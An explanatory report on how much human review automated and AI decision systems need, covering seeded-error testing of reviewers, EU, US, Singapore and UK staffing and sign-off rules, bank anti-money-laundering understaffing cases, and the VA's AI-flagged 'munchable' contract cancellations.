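| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Cases reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

The computer did not refer cases to investigators at random. Those cases may have differed from the start, so the investigators may not be the reason the error rate was half as high. The review also left out 4,955 cases that people had already appealed. It covered only people who had received a penalty, so its figures omit everyone whom investigators cleared, including those they were right to clear.

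The investigators' detection rate could have been almost anything, depending on how many of the cases they received were wrong. If 85% were wrong, as in the automated group, and the investigators never cleared a guilty person, they must have caught 86% of the errors for 44% of their penalties to be wrong. But if only 44% of the cases they received were wrong, they could have caught no errors and produced the same figures.

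Partway through the review of cases in which staff had been involved, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $462 a week for all 13 weeks, including those spent on benefits. An investigator who looked at the same average would see the same apparent fraud. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator could perhaps have done before issuing the penalty.

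### Measuring the detection rate with seeded errors

Someone outside the review team makes seeded errors for the review queue by copying real invoices and altering them, for instance by raising a quantity or changing a bank account. The software blocks payment of these copies, so the company loses no money if a reviewer misses one. Reviewers should know that the company seeds errors but not which invoices it has altered.

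If reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. Reviewing all 50 at 12 minutes each takes ten hours. Catching 140 of 200 gives the same estimate with a narrower interval, 63% to 76%.

Fifty seeded errors a month is enough to monitor the team but not to grade individuals. Each of the 17 reviewers would see about three a month, or 35 a year, and someone who caught 25 of 35 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 55% to 84%. The company should also count how many correct invoices reviewers reject, because a person who rejects everything will catch every seeded error.

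The interval allows only for chance, but the seeded errors can also bias the result. If they are more obvious than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high. They also include only the kinds of mistake their creator thought of. In a queue with 50 real errors among 10,000 cases, adding 50 more doubles the error rate, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. A single test may therefore measure a level of attention that disappears when the test ends, which is a good reason to keep adding seeded errors all year.

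### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, independently of one another. The first misses 40%, and the second misses 40% of those, so 16% get past both. Together they catch 84%:

1 − (0.40 × 0.40) = 0.84

In practice, two reviewers miss some of the same errors. If nothing in the file would reveal the error in 20% of wrong invoices, neither reviewer can catch those. Reviewers who each catch 60% of all errors are then catching 75% of the detectable ones. Together they catch 75% of all errors, not the 84% they would catch if all their misses were independent. Relying on each other also reduces the benefit of having two reviewers. The second may check less carefully after seeing a colleague's approval, and the first may relax because somebody else will look. The table uses invented rates to show how much this could matter.

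| Situation | First reviewer catches | Second catches, of those the first missed | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| A fifth of errors invisible in the file | 60% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Second reviewer relies on the first | 60% | 30% | 72% |
| Each relies on the other | 50% | 30% | 65% |

In the last case, the company pays for a second review and gains only five points over one reviewer working alone. It can measure its own reviewers' combined catch rate by giving both the same seeded errors and counting the errors that at least one of them catches.

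Groups do best when their members make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, for this reason, groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone in a study of over 40,000 diagnoses. The study used realistic written cases. In procurement, however, two clerks who look at the same forged invoice may both believe it, so the second clerk will add more by checking something else, such as the warehouse's count or the supplier's phone number in an older record.

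### Which remedies have evidence

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the software's recommendation has the most direct support. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) is more cautious about whether such methods work in professional accounting. It warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first opinion. Deciding first also loses much of the time the software was supposed to save. A company could reasonably require it for large payments and a random sample of the rest. The sample would also provide an independent estimate of the software's error rate.

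*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that reviewers give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the software. This should remove some of the extra work of disagreeing, which discouraged corrections in the experiment with 2,784 people. However, reviewers who must explain every approval may soon start pasting in the same sentence each time.

The evidence on feedback is mixed. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn over time to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a hiring experiment in which telling managers how well they had performed raised the share who delegated to the algorithm from 34% to 50%. This feedback helps if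 the algorithm is better than the managers, but it doesn't teach them to spot its mistakes. Seeded errors may give more useful feedback because a reviewer can learn the same day what they missed, whereas a bad loan can take months to default.

The evidence for limiting reviewers' caseloads is indirect. The Chinese loan officers added less value at peak hours, but Chen and colleagues did not test a cap on cases. When the lender began including loan quality in officers' appraisals, personal ties and approval targets did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the software did more. Better incentives therefore probably do not replace a manageable workload.

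None of these studies tested rotation, in which reviewers regularly switch to other work or other kinds of case. Rotation might restore attention, but it also moves reviewers away from the suppliers and borrowers they know. A company could test it by randomly assigning reviewers to rotate or stay put, then comparing what share of seeded errors each group catches. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in that share from 70% to 80%, it would need about 290 seeded errors in each group. At 50 a month across both groups, that would take almost a year.

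## What financial regulation and AI law require of staffing

No regulator will tell the company in the invoice example to hire 17 reviewers, and most of the rules on automated decisions don't apply to its invoices at all. Banks and lenders do have duties that affect staffing. These duties are of four kinds:

- **A headcount** is a number written into the rule.
- **A sufficient number** leaves the organisation to work out the figure and lets a supervisor dispute it.
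- **Quality of staff** means skills, training or authority, however many people have them.
- **A named accountable person** is someone who answers for the work, whoever does it.

Financial regulation and AI law rarely specify how many staff are needed, and the clearest examples don't concern oversight of automated financial or procurement decisions. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd on camera. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with an exception for police and border authorities where the law considers this disproportionate. EU banking law requires at least two people to direct a bank's business, but sets no number for the staff below them. The invoice company's minimum of two people comes from segregation of duties instead.

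| Kind of duty | Rule | What it requires | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people confirm each biometric match | From 2 December 2027 |
| Headcount | EU banking law | Two people direct each bank | Now |
| Sufficient number | EU algorithmic trading standard, Article 3 | Enough skilled staff to manage trading algorithms | Now |
| Sufficient number | EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A person for every borrower who asks | From 20 November 2026 |
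| Sufficient number | Colorado's SB 26-189 | Human review on request after an adverse decision | From 1 January 2027 |
| Sufficient number | Singapore's AI guidelines, part on capability | Adequate capability and capacity | By 7 October 2028 |
| Quality of staff | EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 |
| Quality of staff | US guidance SR 26-2 | Expert and independent people to challenge models | Now, but not enforceable |
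| Named accountable person | Singapore's AI guidelines, part on oversight | A board and senior managers with clear accountabilities | From 7 October 2027 |
| Named accountable person | US anti-money-laundering law | A designated compliance officer | Now |

The credit directive and the Colorado law don't mention staff numbers. They are in the second group because a lender needs enough people to answer every request.

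### What the AI Act asks of a lender

Most duties in the AI Act concern systems that it classes as high-risk. The Act divides those duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Depending on the risk and the system's autonomy, the provider can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system should be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse a result, and stop the system.

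A lender that buys scoring software is a deployer under the EU AI Act, so Article 26 sets its staffing duty. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support" (paragraph 2, European Commission, *Article 26*). An underwriter who can read a credit file but doesn't know where the software tends to fail is competent but lacks the right training. One who needs a manager's permission to approve a low-scoring applicant probably lacks authority.

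Article 26 doesn't define "support" or mention time. Suppose a lender gives all 3,000 of its recommended refusals each month to one excellent underwriter. One full-time person supplies 95.2 hours of review a month, so the underwriter would have less than two minutes for each file. The lender could argue that it has met the wording of Article 26(2), but the argument is weak. Article 14 aims at effective oversight, and an underwriter with no time to open the file can hardly have the necessary support. No court has settled the point, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

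Article 70 of the Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to have a "sufficient number" of qualified personnel permanently available, but legislators did not include that phrase in the deployer's duties.

Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities, but only to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated, so the deployer can't choose staff numbers without regard to those measures. The provider has to describe the measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take steps to follow the instructions.

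Following the software's manual can therefore require a lender to have a certain number of staff. Suppose the manual requires an underwriter to read the full file before confirming any recommended refusal, and this takes 20 minutes. For 3,000 refusals a month, the lender needs 1,000 hours, or 11 FTE. It can choose the shifts, the office and whether to use contractors. If it hires only three underwriters, they can read about 860 files a month, and the lender will depart from the instructions on the rest.

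Lenders should read those instructions before they buy. Providers have a commercial reason to keep the oversight measures light, since software that needs 11 underwriters is harder to sell than software that needs three.

The lender must also monitor the system and suspend it if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk. Someone with the authority to suspend it therefore has to be reachable. Under the European Commission's text, a financial institution counts as meeting the monitoring duty if it follows the governance rules in financial services law, but it must still assign competent people. Deployers that breach Article 26 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

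### Which financial systems count as high-risk

McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those used to detect fraud. A natural person is a human being, so this entry does not cover scoring a furniture company for a loan. It may cover scoring a sole trader for a business loan, because a sole trader is a natural person.

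The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how it interprets the list. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), they count bank accounts, payment services, mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, but not premium credit cards or special loans for leisure. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

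Under the draft, the fraud exception covers only systems whose main intended purpose is fraud detection, so a lender can't exempt its credit score by adding a fraud flag. Checks for money laundering don't qualify for the exception, but DLA Piper notes that they often fall outside the credit entry anyway because they don't assess anyone's ability to repay. A bank's ordinary payment screening is therefore usually not high-risk, even though it can hold a customer's money within seconds.

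Invoice approval and purchasing are not on the list either. The company that buys 200 chairs can let software match the invoice or rank ten furniture suppliers without coming under Article 26. That can change when the supplier is a person. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the draft treats systems that rank external lawyers, or allocate delivery slots using measures of reliability, as high-risk tools for managing workers. The same group includes software that sets drivers' pay from demand, acceptance rates and passenger ratings. A purchasing department that scores freelancers on past performance could easily have a high-risk system without knowing it.

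According to McCann FitzGerald, the list also includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for public benefits and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It would probably cover a system like Michigan's MiDAS if an EU authority used one to reclaim unemployment benefits.

### A person in the loop does not change the classification

Meaningful human involvement can take a decision out of data protection law's rules on solely automated decisions, but it does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class. According to Data Protection Report, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect" on classification because it can't change the provider's intended purpose for the system. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk under EU AI Act* (2026) adds that the class is not limited to systems that take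 decisions themselves. Software that only recommends refusals to diligent underwriters is still high-risk. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* describes oversight as a requirement that applies once a system is in the class.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose work within a listed use is limited to performing a narrow procedural task, improving something a person has already finished, detecting departures from past decisions, or preparing for an assessment. How people use the system can help show that its task is this limited. Software that sorts applicants' documents into folders might qualify, but credit scoring almost certainly would not, because the exemption excludes profiling and credit scoring evaluates a person's financial position from their data.

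The draft treats programs that divide the work among themselves as a single system when their joint output materially influences what happens to the applicant. For example, one agent might collect bank statements, a second estimate income and a third suggest a decision. Arthur Cox notes that this treatment extends to agents that coordinate linked actions.

A lender can also become the provider. Data Protection Report warns that this happens when an organisation uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose or creates an agent for one. A credit team that builds its own applicant-scoring agent on a commercial language model would have to design the oversight measures, specify how much human work the system needs, and supply that work.

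These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The delay covers Articles 14 and 26. Lenders could use the time to measure how long a proper file review takes and what share of deliberately planted errors their underwriters catch, since both affect how many people they need to recruit.

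The same regulation weakened Article 4, which already applies. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, to their best extent, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. White & Case concludes that businesses run less risk if an individual employee's AI literacy is insufficient. For the next year, the Act's only general requirement for a lender's reviewers is a fairly weak one about training.

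### The trading rule that asks for enough people

EU rules for algorithmic trading come closer to a staffing standard. They apply to investment firms whose software decides when to buy and sell, and at what price, with little or no human intervention. Article 3 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, headed "Staffing", requires such a firm to employ enough staff with the skills to manage its trading systems and algorithms. Those staff need enough technical knowledge of the systems, how to monitor and test them, the trading strategies, and the firm's legal obligations.

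The firm specifies the necessary skills itself, trains people who lack them, and evaluates its staff regularly. Risk and compliance staff need enough knowledge to follow up on automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. Article 3 doesn't define "sufficient", but a firm can work out a minimum number of staff from the work described in Article 16.

Under Article 16, the firm must monitor its algorithmic trading in real time throughout the hours it sends orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader must do this. The monitoring system must produce alerts within five seconds of the event.

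A firm that trades for 8.5 hours a day on 21 days a month needs 178.5 hours of attendance in each role. If an employee is available for 112 hours a month, as in the invoice example, each role takes 1.6 FTE. The two roles must stay separate, so the firm needs about four people if none of them also does other work. One person may be able to watch several algorithms, so doubling the number of algorithms doesn't necessarily double the staff.

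A company whose agents approve invoices has no such duty, but the trading standard is still a useful model. It ties staffing to the hours when the software can act, and requires that whoever monitors the software not report to the person running it. A company could adopt the same rule for its purchasing agents and switch them off when no one is on duty.

### A person for every borrower who asks

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) creates a different kind of work because Article 18 lets borrowers demand human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Borrowers can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, express their point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive applies to most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but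 not to mortgages, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026.

This right is broader than the one in the GDPR, which covers only solely automated decisions. The directive's right applies whenever a decision involves automated processing. The lender whose 11 underwriters read every recommended refusal must therefore also have someone to answer the borrowers who object.

If 10% of the lender's 3,000 refused applicants ask for a review each month, and each review takes 45 minutes, the extra 225 hours of work raise the staff it needs from 11 FTE to 13. At 20%, it needs 16. These rates are guesses, and the real rate will probably depend on how clearly the lender tells applicants about their right to a human assessment. When the lender refuses an application after automated processing, it must tell the applicant about this right and how to contest the decision, so it cannot lawfully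 save staff by hiding the procedure in the small print.

In the United States, Colorado has taken a similar approach. The state's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, would have let people appeal when a high-risk system refused them a loan, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops much of the compliance programme but keeps human review for people who receive an adverse decision. Like the EU directive, it does not specify how many reviewers a lender needs, so a lender can estimate the number only by forecasting how many people will request a review.

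### Singapore's guidelines on oversight and capacity

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued its final AI risk guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that this includes generative AI and AI agents. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider a failure to follow them when it assesses an institution's risk.

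Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's AI risk management guidelines, boards and senior managers are to provide effective oversight with clear accountabilities, and to set the institution's AI risk appetite, policies and procedures (Tan, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*, 2026). Institutions should apply the guidelines in proportion to their risks (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). A small insurer with one chatbot therefore doesn't need the same arrangements as a large bank.

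In its draft guidelines of November 2025, MAS also set out expectations on the "capabilities and capacity needed for the use of AI" (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2025). It asked institutions to allow for automation bias and decision fatigue when they design human oversight (Sanganeria, *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, 2026). Fatigue depends heavily on workload, so an institution that takes it seriously needs some limit on cases per reviewer, though it can choose that limit itself.

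The guidelines' parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capability apply from 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert. An institution might therefore have a senior manager who answers for its AI up to a year before the guidelines expect it to have enough people to run the controls. It would make sense for that manager to ask for the staffing calculation early.

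According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), Singapore's draft rated an AI system's risk by its impact, its complexity and the degree of human involvement, which the draft called reliance. More human involvement could thus lower the rating, whereas the European Commission's draft gives it no weight in deciding whether a system is high-risk. Singapore's approach rewards real review, but also gives institutions a reason to exaggerate it. A bank that claims a lower rating because analysts check every case should have to show how long they spend and how many errors they catch.

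The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) holds financial institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even when a third party develops or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). MAS also intends to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agentic AI, Tan reports.

### American guidance leaves out the newest systems

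On 17 April 2026, the three main US federal bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance's staffing provisions concern the people who test models, who are a separate group from the underwriters and analysts who review individual cases. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A bank with 40 fraud analysts may need only a few people to challenge its fraud model, but hiring more analysts doesn't make up for lacking those people.

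SR 26-2 also describes procedures as specifying how resources are allocated to monitoring and control, but it doesn't suggest an amount. A bank could cite this as a reason to write down its assumptions about hours and cases, which would at least give an examiner something to check.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It therefore covers a conventional credit score, but not an ordinary three-way match or an AI agent that reads and pays invoices. For the agent, which is the most autonomous of the three, the bank must rely on its own risk management and governance practices to decide what controls are appropriate.

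The Federal Reserve says a bank won't face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring SR 26-2, but regulators may still act over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. When the agencies issued the guidance, they also planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Such a request doesn't by itself create a staffing duty.

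### How supervisors treat understaffing

American banks must run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a designated compliance officer, training and independent testing. The law doesn't set the number of analysts who should read the alerts from the bank's software, but a bank with too few can still face a very large penalty.

On 10 October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate that law and to launder money. The bank and its US parent agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion. According to the US Justice Department, three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023.

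TD's senior executives had enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", which required that budgets not rise from year to year, even though the bank's profits and risks were growing. The department found that TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, despite substantial backlogs of alerts.

The prosecutors could make this case by comparing a flat budget with a growing workload and pointing to the backlog, without establishing the correct number of analysts. A similar comparison would count against the invoice company if it kept 17 reviewers while exceptions rose by 10% a year. After five years it would have nearly 12,900 exceptions a month and need 28 FTE.

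TD's automated system also did not monitor 92% of the bank's transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. The unmonitored transactions included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that American banks use for payroll and bills. These transactions produced no automated alerts, so the analysts' queue greatly understated the work. Clearing the backlog would have made the team look adequate while most of the bank's payments remained unmonitored.

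The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also barred TD's two US banks from growing beyond their combined assets of about $434 billion. A bank that lets its business outgrow its controls may therefore be barred from expanding until it fixes them, and the lost growth can cost far more than the bank saved on salaries.

An earlier case shows a more direct link between staff numbers and missed suspicious activity. Federal prosecutors said that from 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software based on how many staff it had, rather than on risk. The bank tested transactions just below the alert threshold and found that a large share, 30% to 80% in 2011, warranted a suspicious activity report. It then stopped the tests. In 2018 it agreed to pay $613 million in penalties.

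U.S. Bank had run the same kind of check that the invoice company would run on the 92,000 invoices nobody sees, and found that its threshold was too high. The threshold kept the analysts' workload down, so an organisation should record its reason whenever it raises a threshold. If the software has improved, the organisation can easily defend the change with test results, but raising a threshold because the queue is too long is evidence of understaffing.

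In 2020 the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, also fined U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 for his part in the failures. Subordinates had warned him in memos that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". FinCEN found that the bank had too few people to review even the capped number of alerts.

Both banks had other failings, and TD employees had taken gift cards from one of the money launderers, so nobody can say how much of either penalty was for understaffing. Anti-money-laundering law is also far stricter than any law that applies to a company's ordinary purchases. But budgets, backlogs, written warnings from staff, and tests that managers stopped after seeing the results all counted against the banks, and similar evidence would be easy to find in most finance departments.

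## Who may commit public money when software recommends the purchase

The law lets only certain officials bind the state to a contract or certify a payment from public funds, so public bodies needed people in their purchasing process long before AI. If a government department wants 200 office chairs, software can rank the suppliers and draft the order, but the purchase still needs an official's authority. This applies even to purchases that data protection law and the EU AI Act do not cover. The rules are good at ensuring that someone signs, but much weaker at ensuring that the person has reviewed the purchase.

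### The American contracting officer

In the US federal government, only a contracting officer can sign a contract. The officer's written certificate of appointment, called a warrant, limits what the officer may commit. If an employee without a warrant places an order, the order doesn't bind the government unless an authorised official ratifies it.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, is partway through its largest rewrite in over 40 years, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026). The new Part 1, which covers contracting officers, came out in May 2025. Agencies adopted it through "class deviations", which let them depart from the codified text, and the Department of Homeland Security tells its contracting officers to follow the new version instead. The first twelve proposals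 to make parts of the rewrite permanent came out on 23 June 2026 (American Subcontractors Association's *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026)).

The codified FAR covers contracting officers in section 1.602. The rewrite keeps the role but moves it to section 1.402, according to a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports that the rewrite is meant to give contracting officers as much authority as practicable. Neither version sets a minimum time for reviewing a recommendation.

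An officer who signs an AI's recommendation has formally made the decision, but American courts sometimes ask whether the officer used independent judgement. In *Schlesinger v. United States* (1968), the Court of Claims refused to uphold the Navy's decision to terminate a contract for default because the Navy had acted under pressure from a congressional committee and had not used its own judgement. A supplier could make a similar argument about an officer who did whatever the software recommended, though no court appears to have ruled on such a claim.

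Federal policy also bars agencies from contracting out inherently governmental functions, work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. Policy Letter 11-01, which the White House's procurement office issued in 2011, lists awarding and terminating contracts among these functions. An agency therefore can't hire a company to choose its suppliers, and it probably can't hire one whose AI agent chooses them. The policy is less clear about software that the agency runs itself, because then no contractor is doing the work.

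Contractors may do work that comes close to these functions, such as helping to evaluate bids, only if the agency has enough staff to oversee them. No specific number of staff is required. GAO found that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had not made sure it had enough staff for this oversight.

### The certifying officer's own money

Payment requires another official, the certifying officer, who confirms that the payment is correct and lawful. Under section 3528 of title 31 of the US Code, the officer may have to repay the government personally if it is not. If a supplier bills for 200 chairs but delivers 190, an officer who certified the full amount could owe the price of the ten missing chairs.

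The head of GAO can excuse an officer who relied on official records and could not have discovered the error with reasonable diligence. An officer who certifies every AI recommendation without opening a file would struggle to show that diligence, but one responsible for 10,000 invoices can't open them all. Where an agency audits vouchers by statistical sample, an officer acting in good faith isn't liable for a voucher outside the sample, as long as the agency diligently tries to recover any wrong payment.

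A purchase normally passes through at least three officials: the contracting officer, the certifying officer, and a disbursing officer who sends the money. Because duties are segregated, someone else usually confirms that the goods arrived. The disbursing officer handles payments in bulk, often at the Treasury, and is unlikely to notice if the wrong supplier won the contract.

### The White House memoranda

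Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, adds duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum's seven minimum practices include training the people who use the output, periodic human review, and human oversight in proportion to the risk (Mondaq). An agency that can't reduce the risk properly must stop using the system (OMB). Agencies had until April 2026 to comply (Brookings).

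The high-impact categories include health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to credit, jobs or important government services (Federal Budget IQ). Ranking office-chair suppliers doesn't fall into any of these categories, but recommending that a hospital's blood-testing contract be ended might, because patients could be harmed. Even for a high-impact use, the agency itself decides how many reviewers are proportionate to the risk.

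A later memorandum, M-26-04, requires agencies to write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into their contracts for language models (Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*). It mainly covers agencies' purchases of AI rather than purchases made by AI.

### Four eyes in the EU institutions

The EU's Financial Regulation (2024/2509) requires at least two people to spend money from the EU's own budget. An authorising officer commits the money and orders the payment, and a different person, the accounting officer, makes it. The regulation binds the European Commission but not a national ministry spending national money.

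Before the authorising officer approves an operation, somebody must check it. Under Article 74, the checker can't be the person who started the operation, or that person's subordinate. Officials call this the four-eyes principle. A purchase therefore needs at least three people: one to start it, one to check it, and one to pay. If the authorising officer leaves the checking to somebody else, it needs a fourth person.

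The article is written as if a member of staff starts each operation. Software might instead pick the supplier and prepare the file, leaving one official to check and approve it. If the software counts as the initiator, only one person takes part in the four-eyes check. It would be safer for one official to read the bids before adopting the recommendation, and for a second to check the first official's work.

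Authorising officers can adjust the intensity of checks to the risk and cost, so a £40 box of paper needs less checking than a building contract. They may owe compensation if they break the rules through gross negligence, which could include approving files without reading them. Each institution must give its financial officers the resources their duties require, so an authorising officer with too few checkers has a legal basis for requesting more. An underwriter under the AI Act has such a basis only if "support" in the Act includes time.

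### The UK puts the duty on the organisation

The UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since 24 February 2025, places its duties on the contracting authority, meaning the public body as a whole. It doesn't name an official who must sign or set a number of reviewers. For central government, personal responsibility comes from the Treasury's *Managing Public Money*. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers to Parliament for its spending and delegates authority to others. (In the EU regulation, the same title belongs to the person who makes the payments.)

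The Act makes a careless evaluation risky. After most competitions, the authority must give bidders a summary that explains their scores, then wait at least eight working days before signing. A losing bidder can use that time to go to court, where an official who can't explain why the software gave a bid four out of ten would struggle to defend that score. But the software can write the explanation too, so a well-written summary isn't evidence that anyone read the bid.

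British guidance on AI in procurement has focused on suppliers. Procurement Policy Note 017, from February 2025, deals mostly with companies that use AI to write bids, and advises buyers to plan for more bids and more questions. That can require much more staff time. If three evaluators each spend four hours on a bid, going from ten bids to 20 raises the total from 120 hours to 240. The government's *AI Playbook*, published the same month, calls for meaningful human control at the right stages of a system's use, but gives no estimate of how much time that takes.

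| Rules | People one purchase needs | Has an official who signs an AI's recommendation decided? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Normally three, plus someone to receive the goods | In form, yes, but a court may ask whether the officer used independent judgement |
| EU institutions | At least three | In form, yes, if a separate person checked the operation first |
| UK central government | No number in the Act, usually two or more through segregation of duties | The authority has decided, and must be able to explain the scores |

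### The VA's "munchable" contracts

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, looked for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE engineer with no background in government or health care, started work on 17 March and finished the first version of an AI tool the next day, ProPublica reports. The tool processed roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and labelled the contracts it classified as inessential "munchable".

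The software flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. According to ProPublica's analysis of the instructions, Lavingia had told it to cancel anything that didn't directly support patient care, and it flagged a contract for internet connectivity.

Lavingia put the flagged contracts at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees. He says no contract was ended without human review, and the VA says its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed decisions several times. But many people inside the department told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final choice. In a June 2025 Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee letter, senators objected that the use of AI had cut out meaningful input from career experts. There seems to be no public record of how long anyone spent on each flagged contract.

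The best evidence on review time comes from an earlier round, before the tool existed. On 21 February 2025, VA officials received 1,049 contract actions and had less than 11 hours to review them, get approval from deputy under secretaries, and report on them, according to the VA inspector general's September 2026 report, as described in Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). At 30 minutes each, the reviews would have taken about 525 hours, or 48 people working for 11 hours without a break. The VA had roughly 3,000 contracting staff, so it probably had enough reviewers, but the senior approvers were a tighter constraint. Ten approvers doing nothing else all day would have had about six minutes for each contract action.

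Some offices missed the deadline. According to one VA director, the department's advisers and DOGE then ordered the terminations to go ahead. An unfinished review therefore had the same effect as approving the termination, which is the opposite of the default that Besanson recommends for AI agents. In March 2025 the VA said that career experts could stop a cancellation they thought would harm veterans, but this authority was little use to anyone who ran out of time. For one earlier request, staff had 255 characters to justify keeping a contract.

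The inspector general still found that the terminations generally complied with the rules (Heckman, 2026, *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). Those rules give the government wide freedom to end a contract for its own convenience and require only that the right officer follow the right steps. But an officer whose superiors ordered the termination would fail the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement for lack of discretion.

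The VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions that the inspector general examined. Those 435 were worth about $1.1 billion, whereas the department had first reported $120.9 billion, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*. About 1,300 entries on one of the VA's lists were supply contracts that had reached their normal end, so the figures don't show that reviewers rejected 80% of the proposed cancellations. The 2,210 actions are also not the AI's list, although the two are similar in size. ProPublica could identify only about two dozen cancelled contracts that the tool had flagged.

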